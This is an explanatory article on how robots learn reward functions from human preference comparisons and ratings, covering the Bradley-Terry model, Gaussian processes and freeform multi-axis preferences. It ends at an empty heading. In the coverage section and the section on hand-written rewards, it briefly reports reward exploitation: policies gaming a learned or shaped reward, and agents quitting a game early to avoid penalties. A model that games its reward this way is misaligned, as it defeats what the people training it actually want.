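# Learning robot reward functions from human preferences and ratings: what labels cost and why they cover only part of the state space

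## Why robots learn rewards from human judgements

Reward learning from human judgements teaches a robot a task without requiring anyone to write a formula for success or demonstrate the task. A person watches short recordings of the robot's behaviour and either picks the better of two or rates one on a scale. A program fits a scoring function to these answers, and the robot practises until it scores well. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get a higher numerical score. It is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither program nor perform. Its persistent weakness is that people have time to judge only a small share of what a robot does.

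### A robot, a box and some vocabulary

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) gave a robot the task of picking up a small cardboard box. The robot was a seven-joint arm with a five-fingered hand that had fifteen joints of its own. The box was 7.5 centimetres long, and they put 350 grams of metal bars inside so that the hand could not lift it with a very unstable grip or by squashing the cardboard. The robot had no camera and sensed the box only through the forces at its fingertips.

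The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles, the fingertip forces and the position of the box. An *action* is what the robot does in a state, such as closing the thumb by a few degrees, and the *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Running the policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, usually one or two seconds, that a person can watch as a clip.

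A *reward function* scores each state and action by how desirable it is, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards over a segment or a whole run. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, let the reward depend on the state alone and define the quantity as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h)\right]$$

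π is the policy, s_h is the state at step h, and r is the reward function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The expectation averages over everything that can vary between runs, including where the robot starts and how the environment responds to its actions.

Each policy has a *state distribution*, which is how often it visits each state. A clumsy policy spends much of its time with the box tipped over and the fingers closed on air, while a skilled policy rarely reaches those states and usually has its fingers pressed against the cardboard. Training therefore changes which states the robot visits as it changes the policy, and much of the trouble with learned rewards comes from this change.

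(The experiment with the box was coarser than this step-by-step picture. The policy set the fifteen finger joints for each attempt, and a person rated the attempt as a whole.)

### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

Someone has to supply the robot's reward function, but there is no reliable measure of success for grasping to put in it. Engineers have devised many measures of grasp stability, yet Daniel and colleagues point out that grasps people teach by guiding the robot's hand do better than grasps computed from those measures.

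Daniel and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for reaching a certain total force across the fingertips. By the end of training, the robot picked up the box reliably in two trials and in ten of fifteen grasps in a third. But it did not keep the box in its original orientation, which the experimenters wanted and which is hard to express as a formula over finger forces. With a reward model (an estimate of the reward function, fitted to human labels) that used the same force readings, the robot learned stable, correctly oriented grasps in all three trials. Three trials are not many, and Daniel and colleagues call their hand-written reward naive. A patient engineer might well have found a better one, but that would have taken time and effort, and the engineer would have to start again for the next task.

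A reward can also describe the task correctly but give the robot nothing to learn from. If the robot gets 1 for lifting a box and 0 for everything else, an untrained policy that never lifts the box gets the same score on every attempt. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, such as moving the fingers near the box, but a policy may then collect those rewards without finishing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid its penalties.

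For many household jobs, it is hard even to begin writing a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. In swarm robotics, the designer knows what the swarm should do together but not what to reward in a single robot.

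### Demonstrating and judging

The obvious alternative to human judgements is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and a program infers a reward function that would explain the demonstration. This works for many tasks, including grasping, as the hand-guided grasps show, so the case for judgements can't be that demonstrations fail in general.

Learning from demonstrations fails when the person cannot give a good one. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, mention robots with more motors than any simple control interface can handle, and helicopters, which take an expert to fly even in simulation. Fast movements are also a problem; Daniel and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to throw a basketball. In the journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) note that a demonstrator needs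 to be good both at the task and at performing it on a robot. Few people have the second skill.

Bodies differ as well. A human arm and a robot arm usually have different degrees of freedom, so the robot may be unable to reproduce the movement at all. When a person instead judges what the robot has already done, the behaviour is feasible by construction, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, observe. Kaufmann and colleagues add some difficulties that remain even with a capable demonstrator. Demonstrations generally do not pin down a reward function robustly, the learner struggles to outdo its teacher, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. (Someone who drives fast may still want a cautious robot car.)

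Judging a behaviour requires less of a person than performing it, because they only have to know whether one behaviour comes closer to the goal than another. Knox and Stone argued in 2008 that evaluating a performance takes less thought than giving it, though they offered this as intuition and did not measure it. In their 2009 study, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, nineteen people trained a program on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock between two hills to build enough momentum to climb out. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better. This is only weak support for the argument, because the group was so small.

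Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged hopping robot to do a backflip with 900 queries, in less than an hour. No human has the body to demonstrate that movement, and they saw no clear way to write a reward for it. They gave the feedback for this task themselves, so the result shows that human judgements can teach such a movement, but not that untrained judges could do the same.

A single judgement carries less information than a demonstration, which can matter when there are only a few of either. Daniel and colleagues compared the two on a simulated task in which a movement had to pass through set points. With two points and five human inputs, demonstrations scored about 994 and ratings 971. With twenty inputs, ratings scored slightly higher, 999 to 996, and on the easier task with one point they scored higher throughout. The comparison counts inputs rather than the time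 they took, which probably favours demonstrations.

People also cannot judge what they cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint torques from the standard simulated robot tasks they used, because viewers cannot see torque directly in a clip.

### From judgements to a policy

The robot runs its policy while a program records the behaviour and cuts it into segments. The program sends a person *queries*, each asking for either a *comparison* (which of two segments is better) or a *rating* (where one segment falls on a scale such as bad, neutral, good). A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the answers as well as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise predicted reward. People may label a fixed set of recordings once (*offline labelling*) or keep labelling the current policy's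 behaviour throughout training (*online labelling*).

Most robots act too fast for a person to score every step, which is a reason to train a reward model instead. In the Mountain Car experiment, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, or 24,000 times an hour, while Knox and Stone assumed that no trainer reacts in under 0.2 seconds. They concluded that a trainer can't label several steps per second one at a time, so they spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A simulation can run slower to suit the trainer, but a helicopter in flight may not be able to.

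Volume is the larger obstacle. Christiano and colleagues were working with learning systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and reckoned that human feedback had to shrink by several orders of magnitude before anyone could afford it. People in their experiments judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Even the grasping robot, a far smaller affair, made 150 attempts in each trial and asked for ratings of only 6, 12 and 27 of them. (The 27 came in a trial where a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find another way to grip.)

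The reward model stands in for the person when judging behaviour the person has not labelled. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how much human time and effort the labels take, and on what happens in states that have no labels. *Coverage* is how well the labelled states represent the states a policy visits. Where coverage is poor, the reward model extrapolates, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. This can lead to *reward exploitation*, in which a policy scores high on the reward model but does badly by the person's standard. The most obvious way to improve coverage is to collect more labels, which takes more human time and effort.

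### Early systems, 2008 to 2017

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, was among the early systems to fit an explicit model of a trainer's feedback. The trainer watches and signals approval or disapproval, and the program learns to predict that signal for each state and action. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone did not have it maximise a sum of future rewards, because they assumed that the trainer had thought about the consequences before reacting. TAMER therefore learns something closer to a direct judgement of actions than to a reward function in the sense above.

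In 2009, Knox and Stone reported that Tetris programs trained by nine people learned quickly and then levelled off, clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first 500.

In 2011 Akrour and colleagues proposed a way for robots to learn from comparisons, with swarm robots in mind, for which good simulators did not exist. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program estimates the policies' returns from the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to find a new candidate. They aimed to use only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, and tested the method on one robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots learning to move in step. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Cheng and colleagues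 with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning the same year. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues added a rule for choosing which policy to show the expert next, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough on Mountain Car and on a cancer-treatment test problem.

These experts ranked whole runs. Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked about trajectory segments instead. According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson's team assumed that the reward measures distance to some unknown target policy, and got its answers from a *simulated teacher*, a program that replies to queries in place of a person. Whether the method would work with real people remained open.

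Christiano and colleagues kept the short segments, used real people, and replaced the simple models of earlier work with deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They report that their continuous tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's experiments. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, because a clip is much shorter than a run. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, and human answers were typically only slightly less effective than those of a simulated teacher. The results with human labels come from one run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the tasks.

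Christiano and colleagues used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning". "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use from 2021, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as the wider term, covering ratings, corrections and natural language as well as comparisons.

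## How comparisons become a reward function

Turning comparisons into a reward for every step requires a model of how people choose, which gives the probability of each possible answer given the predicted rewards. A program then searches for the rewards that make the answers people gave most probable.

### The Bradley-Terry model

If r̂(s, a) is the reward that the reward model predicts for action a in state s, the predicted return of a segment σ is

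$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

People sometimes choose the segment with the lower return, either because they press the wrong key or because the two clips are nearly equal. The probability of choosing the first segment should therefore be one half when the returns are equal, and should rise towards 1 as the first return grows relative to the second.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with this property in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the odds of choosing one item over another are the ratio of their strengths. Christiano and colleagues took the exponential of a segment's predicted return as its strength. If P is the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2, then

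$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

and solving for P gives

$$P=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The probability that the person prefers the first segment depends only on the difference between the two predicted returns. With predicted returns of 2 and 1, it is 0.731. A difference of 2 would make it 0.881, and a difference of 5 would make it 0.993. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap in points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other.

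The model adds up rewards without regard to order, so a good moment counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. It also assumes that a sum can express what people care about. Christiano and colleagues told raters comparing clips of an arm reaching towards a dot to prefer one that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout over one that was near for a while and far for a while. A sum can express this preference if the penalty is the square of the distance, because two steps at distance 1 then give a total penalty of 2, while one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give 4. For the hopping robot, raters were told to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. A sum can only approximate this strict priority, by giving rightward movement a much larger weight.

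### Fitting the rewards to the answers

The program stores each comparison with a number μ, which is 1 if the person preferred the first segment and 0 if they preferred the second. It then measures how badly the reward model predicted the answer with the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P)$$

In the example, the reward model gave the first segment a 0.731 chance of being preferred. If the person picks the first segment, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the person picks the second, the loss is −log 0.269, or 1.313. The program adds up these losses over all the comparisons and adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the total.

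The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is P − μ, and its magnitude determines the size of the correction. When P is 0.731, an answer that agrees with the prediction increases the difference, with a slope of magnitude 0.269. An answer that disagrees reduces the difference, with a slope of magnitude 0.731, so unexpected answers change the reward model most. Once the model correctly predicts a preference with a difference of 5, another answer of the same kind has almost no effect.

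This becomes a problem when the surprise is a slip of the finger. If the predicted difference is 10 and the person hits the wrong key, the loss is about 10, and it grows without limit as the difference grows. A few such slips could distort the reward model badly. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is, and so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The probability becomes

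$$P'=0.9\,P+0.05$$

which turns 0.731 into 0.708. For close pairs like this one the change is small. For lopsided pairs it matters a lot, because no answer can now have a probability below 0.05 and no single loss can exceed 3.0. The figure of 10% is an assumption, and a rater who is tired or unfamiliar with the task could easily do worse.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. If the constant is c and each segment has k steps, both returns rise by kc, so their difference and the predicted answer stay the same.

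The constant is harmless if every run of the robot also has the same length, because it then changes every policy's return equally. But if a run ends when the robot falls over, a large positive constant rewards the robot for each step it stays up, whatever else it does, and a large negative one makes falling early the best way to limit the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to have an average of zero. They also removed endings that depended on the robot's behaviour, though their reason was that the timing of an ending reveals information about the task.

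Scale is a subtler matter. Doubling every reward leaves the order of all segments unchanged, but it turns the probability in the example from 0.731 into 0.881. The scale that fits best therefore depends on how consistently people choose. One can make this explicit by writing the model with a consistency parameter β:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Only the product of β and the rewards affects the answers. The usual model sets β to 1, which measures reward in units of the rater's noise. Two raters with the same preferences would therefore produce rewards on different scales if one paid less attention. When a difference between clips is hard to see, people also answer less consistently, so the learned difference in reward is small even if they would care about it a great deal once they noticed it.

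With a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes, the reward model can rank every pair correctly. Once it does, multiplying all the rewards by a larger number always lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best. Christiano and colleagues limited the scale with a penalty on large network weights, which they adjusted to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the comparisons used for fitting. For the robot tasks, they also rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 before training the policy.

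### From a verdict on a clip to rewards for its steps

A person's answer applies to a whole segment and doesn't show which moment made the difference. The loss depends on the rewards only through their sum over each segment, so a single comparison pushes the reward of every step in the preferred segment up, and every step in the other segment down, by the same amount. Working out which steps made the difference takes many comparisons.

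Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a hopping robot leaps and then stumbles to one in which it stands still and then stumbles in the same way. The update raises the predicted rewards for the leap and the first clip's stumble, and lowers those for standing still and the second clip's stumble. Because the reward model gives similar steps similar rewards, the two changes for the stumbles roughly cancel, leaving a higher reward for leaping than for standing still. This depends on leaps and stumbles appearing separately often enough. If every leap in the labelled clips ends in a stumble, no number of comparisons can determine the reward for the leap alone.

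Comparisons are also harder when segments begin in different situations, because a person may prefer a clip for the robot's good starting position. Christiano and colleagues could not put their robots into arbitrary starting states, so they told raters to judge only the events in the clip. For video games, raters also had to ignore how the player had reached that point, including how many lives were left.

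With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better on the robot tasks than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues speculate that imprecise credit helped because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which would give an unskilled policy something to learn from.

Longer clips spread the credit from each comparison over more steps. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. They found longer clips considerably more useful per clip but considerably less useful per frame. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each clip has 60 steps, that bit has to cover 120 steps.

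Shortening the clips to a single step doesn't solve this. In a test with 700 answers from a simulated teacher, single steps gave much worse results than clips, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. Short clips never confuse a simulated teacher, so longer clips must have some advantage besides being easier for people to follow.

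How easily human raters can understand a clip also matters. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues therefore aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. With shorter clips, raters spend most of their effort working out the situation and see little behaviour to judge.

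### Three forms of reward model

The Bradley-Terry loss works with any reward model that outputs a number. The choice of model determines how far an answer about one piece of behaviour applies to others, and so largely determines how many answers the program needs.

The simplest model is linear. A designer chooses a list of features φ, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

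$$R(\xi)=w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a model of this kind to learn how people want a car to drive. Each answer narrows the range of likely weights. If trajectory A is 2 units faster than B but leaves 1 unit less room, a person who prefers A probably weights speed more than half as much as room. Other weights become less probable but are not excluded, because answers are noisy. Sadigh and colleagues chose each question to narrow the range as much as possible, and proved a bound on the number of rounds their method needs.

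Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory has the higher reward, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1. With four features, the program then has to estimate little more than the proportions between four weights, so a linear model can be learned from few answers. Using a linear model means assuming that the designer's features include everything that matters and that each feature is worth the same per unit everywhere.

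That assumption fails for a robot playing a kind of mini-golf in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020). Ten people assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot had to discover those scores by asking the participants to compare shots. It controlled only the speed and angle of each shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle always has its maximum at an extreme, such as the hardest possible shot to the far left, so it can't favour a target in the middle. Using the distance to each target as a feature could fix this, but the designer would then have to know where the targets are.

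Bıyık and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. It still computes the reward from a short list of features, but assumes only that similar feature values have similar rewards. For any trajectory, it estimates the reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, which grows with distance from the trajectories people have compared. They replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with a model in which human error follows a normal distribution. The probability of an answer still depends on the difference in reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and they fixed that constant by setting the reward to zero at one arbitrary point.

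After 15 carefully chosen questions to each person, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of answers to new questions correctly, against 62% for the linear model. When the robot took the shot each model ranked best, people rated the Gaussian process's shot 6.9 on a nine-point scale and the linear model's 3.4. With randomly chosen questions, the Gaussian process also predicted only 62% correctly, though its shots still scored 5.1. The Gaussian process's flexibility therefore helped the robot play better, but the gain in prediction also depended on good questions. Each person answered only five test questions, and the task was bound to be hard for a linear model in speed and angle. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up.

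Gaussian processes need much more computation as the number of features grows, so someone still has to summarize each trajectory in a few numbers. A neural network avoids this step because it can take the robot's observations and actions directly as input. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have 4,096 weights, nearly six times the number of human comparisons they collected per task. That is too few comparisons to determine each weight, so the network's output away from the labelled segments depends heavily on its design and on the penalty for large weights. For video games, where the network took images as input, they collected 5,500 comparisons per game.

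Those numbers are what Christiano and colleagues collected, not necessarily the minimum a neural network needs. The researchers point out that the true rewards in their robot tasks were at most quadratic functions of the observations, so a simpler model would have been enough. They chose a neural network because it could also learn more complex rewards.

More recent work starts from pretrained networks. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model by adapting a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, which had been pretrained on images and text. They used between 239 and 325 pairs of recordings per task on a real robot arm. That is fewer pairs than Christiano and colleagues used with a far smaller network, but Torne and Mahajan's annotators answered several questions about each pair.

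### Ties and strength of preference

People often can't choose between two clips, and forcing them to would add noise. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie, recorded as μ = ½, which makes the loss lowest when the two predicted returns are equal. In the earlier example, with returns of 2 and 1, a tie gives a loss of 0.813, and training moves the returns closer together. Ties are informative as long as they are not too common. Raters could also answer "can't tell", for instance when a pendulum had swung off the edge of the screen, and the program discarded those pairs.

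A comparison gets the same label whether a person finds one segment slightly better or far better. The Bradley-Terry model can recover the size of the gap from how consistently people choose, but this takes many comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the choice with a slider on which the person shows how much they prefer one trajectory. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the method with answers between −1 and 1 and a reward function with unknown weights.

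One of its measures of success compares the best trajectory the robot can plan under the learned weights with the best trajectory under the person's real weights. It divides the true reward of the first by the true reward of the second. A reward model with somewhat wrong weights can still score well if it leads to nearly the right behaviour.

Using the slider is more demanding than making a plain choice, because people have to mean roughly the same thing by a given position each time. Wilde and colleagues therefore built a probabilistic model of how people use the slider. In simulation, learning with this model worked better than learning from plain choices, and their two user studies suggested the same for real people.

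### Comparative language

A comparison doesn't show why someone prefers one recording, even if they also say how strongly they prefer it. They may like the robot's speed or its distance from the stove, and the program needs further comparisons to determine which. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead showed people one trajectory and asked how it should change. A typical answer would be "move farther from the stove".

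A program has to connect words with movements before it can use such sentences. Hirota and colleagues trained one network to represent each trajectory as a vector φ and another to represent each sentence as a vector ψ. They used pairs of trajectories, each labelled with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, such as "move faster". Training aligned each sentence vector with the difference between the two trajectory vectors. Adding the vector for "move farther from the stove" to a trajectory's vector then gives φ + ψ, which represents an imaginary trajectory that stays farther from the stove.

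The program treats the sentence as a comparison in which the person prefers the imaginary trajectory φ + ψ to the real one, φ, so it can apply the Bradley-Terry model. Hirota and colleagues also noticed that someone who mentions the stove has chosen not to mention speed or anything else, so they added comparisons in which the person prefers the change they asked for to others they could have asked for. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

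Ten people tested the method on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, where the arm had to pick up a spoon while keeping clear of a pan. Each person gave 20 answers in language and 20 ordinary comparisons, in varying order, and after every five rated the trajectory that the reward model scored highest. Over the whole session, ratings were higher with language, and the difference was statistically significant. However, eight of the ten people called comparisons convenient, while six said the same of language.

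This is a small study, and the robot chose from only 32 recorded trajectories. The method also required more than the 20 answers. Before anyone could give feedback, Hirota and colleagues needed 321 trajectories and 496 sentences to train the two networks, and they wrote the underlying features by hand. The reward model can only use remarks about objects that appeared in this earlier training.

Their simulations also showed that as the number of ordinary comparisons grew, the reward model got better at predicting preferences between trajectories in general, but the trajectory it ranked highest got worse by the true reward. The Bradley-Terry loss averages over all the pairs that people judge, and few of those pairs may compare the high-ranked trajectories that the robot is trained to produce.

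### Freeform preferences

Torne and colleagues kept comparisons but let people make several about each pair of recordings. Annotators watch two complete recordings side by side and say which is better on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or the quality of the plating when a robot puts toast on a plate. A single overall verdict can be hard to give when, for example, one robot picks up the toast with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic, and the other uses the spatula but drops the toast.

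The reward model takes the name of the axis as an extra input, written in ordinary words, so that "fast" and "speed" can share what the network learns. If a person judges a pair of trajectories τ on K axes, with names l₁ to l_K, the loss is the sum of K Bradley-Terry losses:

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mu_k\log P_k+(1-\mu_k)\log(1-P_k)\Big],\qquad P_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau^1\mid l_k)-\hat r(\tau^2\mid l_k))}}$$

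Here r̂(τ | l) is the predicted return of the whole recording on axis l, and μ_k is the answer on axis k. Torne and colleagues drop ties. They train the policy to reproduce recorded actions given the scores those recordings received, rather than to maximise a single reward summed over the axes. They then give the policy high scores as input on the axes they want.

They compared this with two versions of the ordinary method, which asks for one overall preference per pair. One version used the same number of pairs. The other aimed for the same number of answers, so annotators had to see far more pairs (about 1,500 instead of 295 for the toast task). A third baseline imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's successful runs. The success rates below come from 20 runs on the real robot per method for each task.

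| Task | Freeform | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Imitation of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The bowl task favours freeform preferences, because a single overall preference can't specify which of three bowls the policy should use. Excluding that task, freeform preferences still average 73%, against 39% for overall preferences with more pairs. For the shorts task, Torne and colleagues found it too expensive to match the number of answers fully, so that comparison somewhat favours their method. Annotators made up their own axes only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. The researchers fixed the axes in advance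 for the other three tasks.

How the policy learns from the scores also matters, and in one simulated task it mattered far more than keeping the axes separate during labelling. The task was to put two objects into the right containers. Policies trained on freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time and those trained on overall preferences with more pairs 79%, a difference within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues instead averaged the freeform scores into a single number and gave high-scoring recordings more weight in training, success fell to 18%.

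Separate axes helped more when no single recording had all the desired qualities. In another simulation, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the demonstrations contained fast movements only to the left-hand peg. The policy trained on freeform preferences took about 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on a larger number of overall preference pairs.

The axes also seem to help with credit assignment. Torne and colleagues plotted the learned rewards over one recording of the robot setting a table. With separate axes, the reward for placing each item changed around the moment the robot placed it. The model fitted to overall preferences produced a large spike near the end, when the robot wasn't completing anything important. An overall judgment of a long recording puts almost no limit on which moments the model can credit, while a question about the cup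 narrows them down.

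## How ratings become a reward function

A program can also learn a reward function from ratings, which may be numbers or a few named classes. In reward sketching, the person marks a score continuously while the recording plays. Unlike a comparison, which gives only an order, a rating seems to give the reward value itself. Researchers differ in how literally they take the numbers, because people use scales unevenly and their standards shift.

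### Fitting numerical ratings

In Daniel and colleagues' grasping experiment, an expert rated grasps from −1000 to 1000. The researchers assumed that each rating equals the grasp's true reward plus a random error with variance β, and fitted a model that predicts the reward from a few features of the attempt, in this case the fingertip forces.

A reward model that uses only a few features needs fewer ratings. In a simulated test, an arm with five joints had to reach a target, and its movement depended on 100 control parameters. After 50 ratings, the arm reached significantly better with a reward model that used five joint features than with one that used the 100 parameters directly.

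The model is a Gaussian process, the same kind that learned mini-golf scores from comparisons. It needs a measure of how similar two outcomes o and o′ are, where an outcome is the list of features for one attempt:

$$k(o,o')=\theta_0^2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right)$$

Here θ₀ sets how widely rewards vary, and θ₁ sets how different two outcomes can be before the reward of one reveals little about the other. For a new outcome o⁺, the predicted reward μ and its variance σ² are

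$$\mu(o^+)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{R},\qquad \sigma^2(o^+)=k(o^+,o^+)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

**R** is the list of ratings so far, **k** lists the similarity of the new outcome to each rated one, and K is the table of similarities among the rated outcomes, with β added along its diagonal. The prediction is a weighted sum of the ratings. The formula for the variance doesn't include the ratings.

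If the expert has rated one grasp at 800, θ₀ is 500, and the rating error has a standard deviation of 100, then a new grasp 0.25θ₁ away has a predicted reward of 746 with a standard deviation of 155. At a distance of θ₁, the prediction is 467 with a standard deviation of 402, and at 3θ₁ it is about 9 with a standard deviation of 500. An unfamiliar grasp therefore gets a score near the middle of the scale, and its large standard deviation means that the score is very uncertain.

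Daniel and colleagues used the standard deviation to decide when to ask for a rating. The program requests one only if

$$\frac{\sigma(o^+)}{\sqrt{\beta}}>\lambda$$

so the uncertainty about the grasp has to be large relative to the expert's own error. They set λ to 3 for the grasping robot. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 for the nearest grasp, which needs no rating, and 4.0 for the grasp at distance θ₁, which does.

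Before this test, the program picks a candidate from the attempts the robot has already made. It can't request a rating for an ideal set of fingertip forces, because it can't determine which joint positions would produce them. In the grasping experiment, it picked the attempt with the highest probability of beating the best one so far. If the expert had already rated that attempt, the program requested no more ratings in that round of 15 attempts. Otherwise it applied the test, and after each new rating it refitted the model and picked again.

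The threshold, λ, took some tuning. In tests on the simulated arm, a simulated teacher gave the true reward plus a random error. Performance was stable for λ up to 1.3, and raising it to 1.5 halved the number of ratings with a moderate loss of performance. Performance also fell at 2, and the arm failed to learn with a threshold several times larger. But the grasping robot learned with a threshold of 3, so a value that works well for one task may not suit another.

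### What the grasping robot learned from a few ratings

The rule for requesting ratings explains why the trial with the broken thumb joint took 27 ratings, compared with 6 and 12 in the other two. The robot improved quickly until the joint failed at about the 80th attempt. It could then no longer make the grasps that had earned good ratings, and its new grasps produced fingertip forces unlike any the expert had rated. The model's standard deviations rose, so the program requested more ratings, even though it had not been programmed to detect a broken thumb.

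Daniel and colleagues also tested the robot on an 18-centimetre wooden pestle, using only the ratings from the first trial with the box. The robot learned to pick up the pestle reliably, although this required different joint positions. The reward model could transfer because it used fingertip forces and not the shape of the object. This was a single trial, with an object of roughly similar size.

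Daniel and colleagues state in the 2015 journal version that they gave the ratings themselves. They knew the robot and what the ratings were for, which probably made their ratings more consistent than a stranger's.

The journal version also introduces a better reason to ask, called expected policy divergence. A rating can improve the reward model without changing what the robot does, for example when it concerns a bad grasp the robot has already abandoned. The program therefore considers what the policy would become after its next update, first with the existing ratings (π̃) and then with one more imagined rating (π*). It asks the expert if the expected difference is at least a chosen threshold κ:

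$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim p(R\mid o)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \kappa$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Trying every possible rating would take too much computation, so Daniel and colleagues suggest trying two, one standard deviation above the prediction and one below. On the simulated arm, this rule led to about the same reward as the older one but used fewer ratings. The older rule kept triggering requests for ratings after the policy had settled.

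### How much a rating can convey

Daniel and colleagues chose ratings because a comparison conveys at most one bit, although they accepted that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. In a 1956 review, the psychologist George Miller reported that people can convey at most 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one dimension, a limit known as *channel capacity*. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b levels, this is about 3 to 15 levels. People can convey more about stimuli that vary in more dimensions.

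A scale from −1000 to 1000 has 2,001 whole numbers, which could carry about 11 bits. By Miller's figures, most of that precision would be noise, which is why the model needs an error term. Daniel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people conveyed slightly more information on a scale than with fixed categories, but the difference was not significant. They did not measure how many bits their own ratings of grasps carried, so the argument depends on experiments with simpler stimuli.

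### Rating classes

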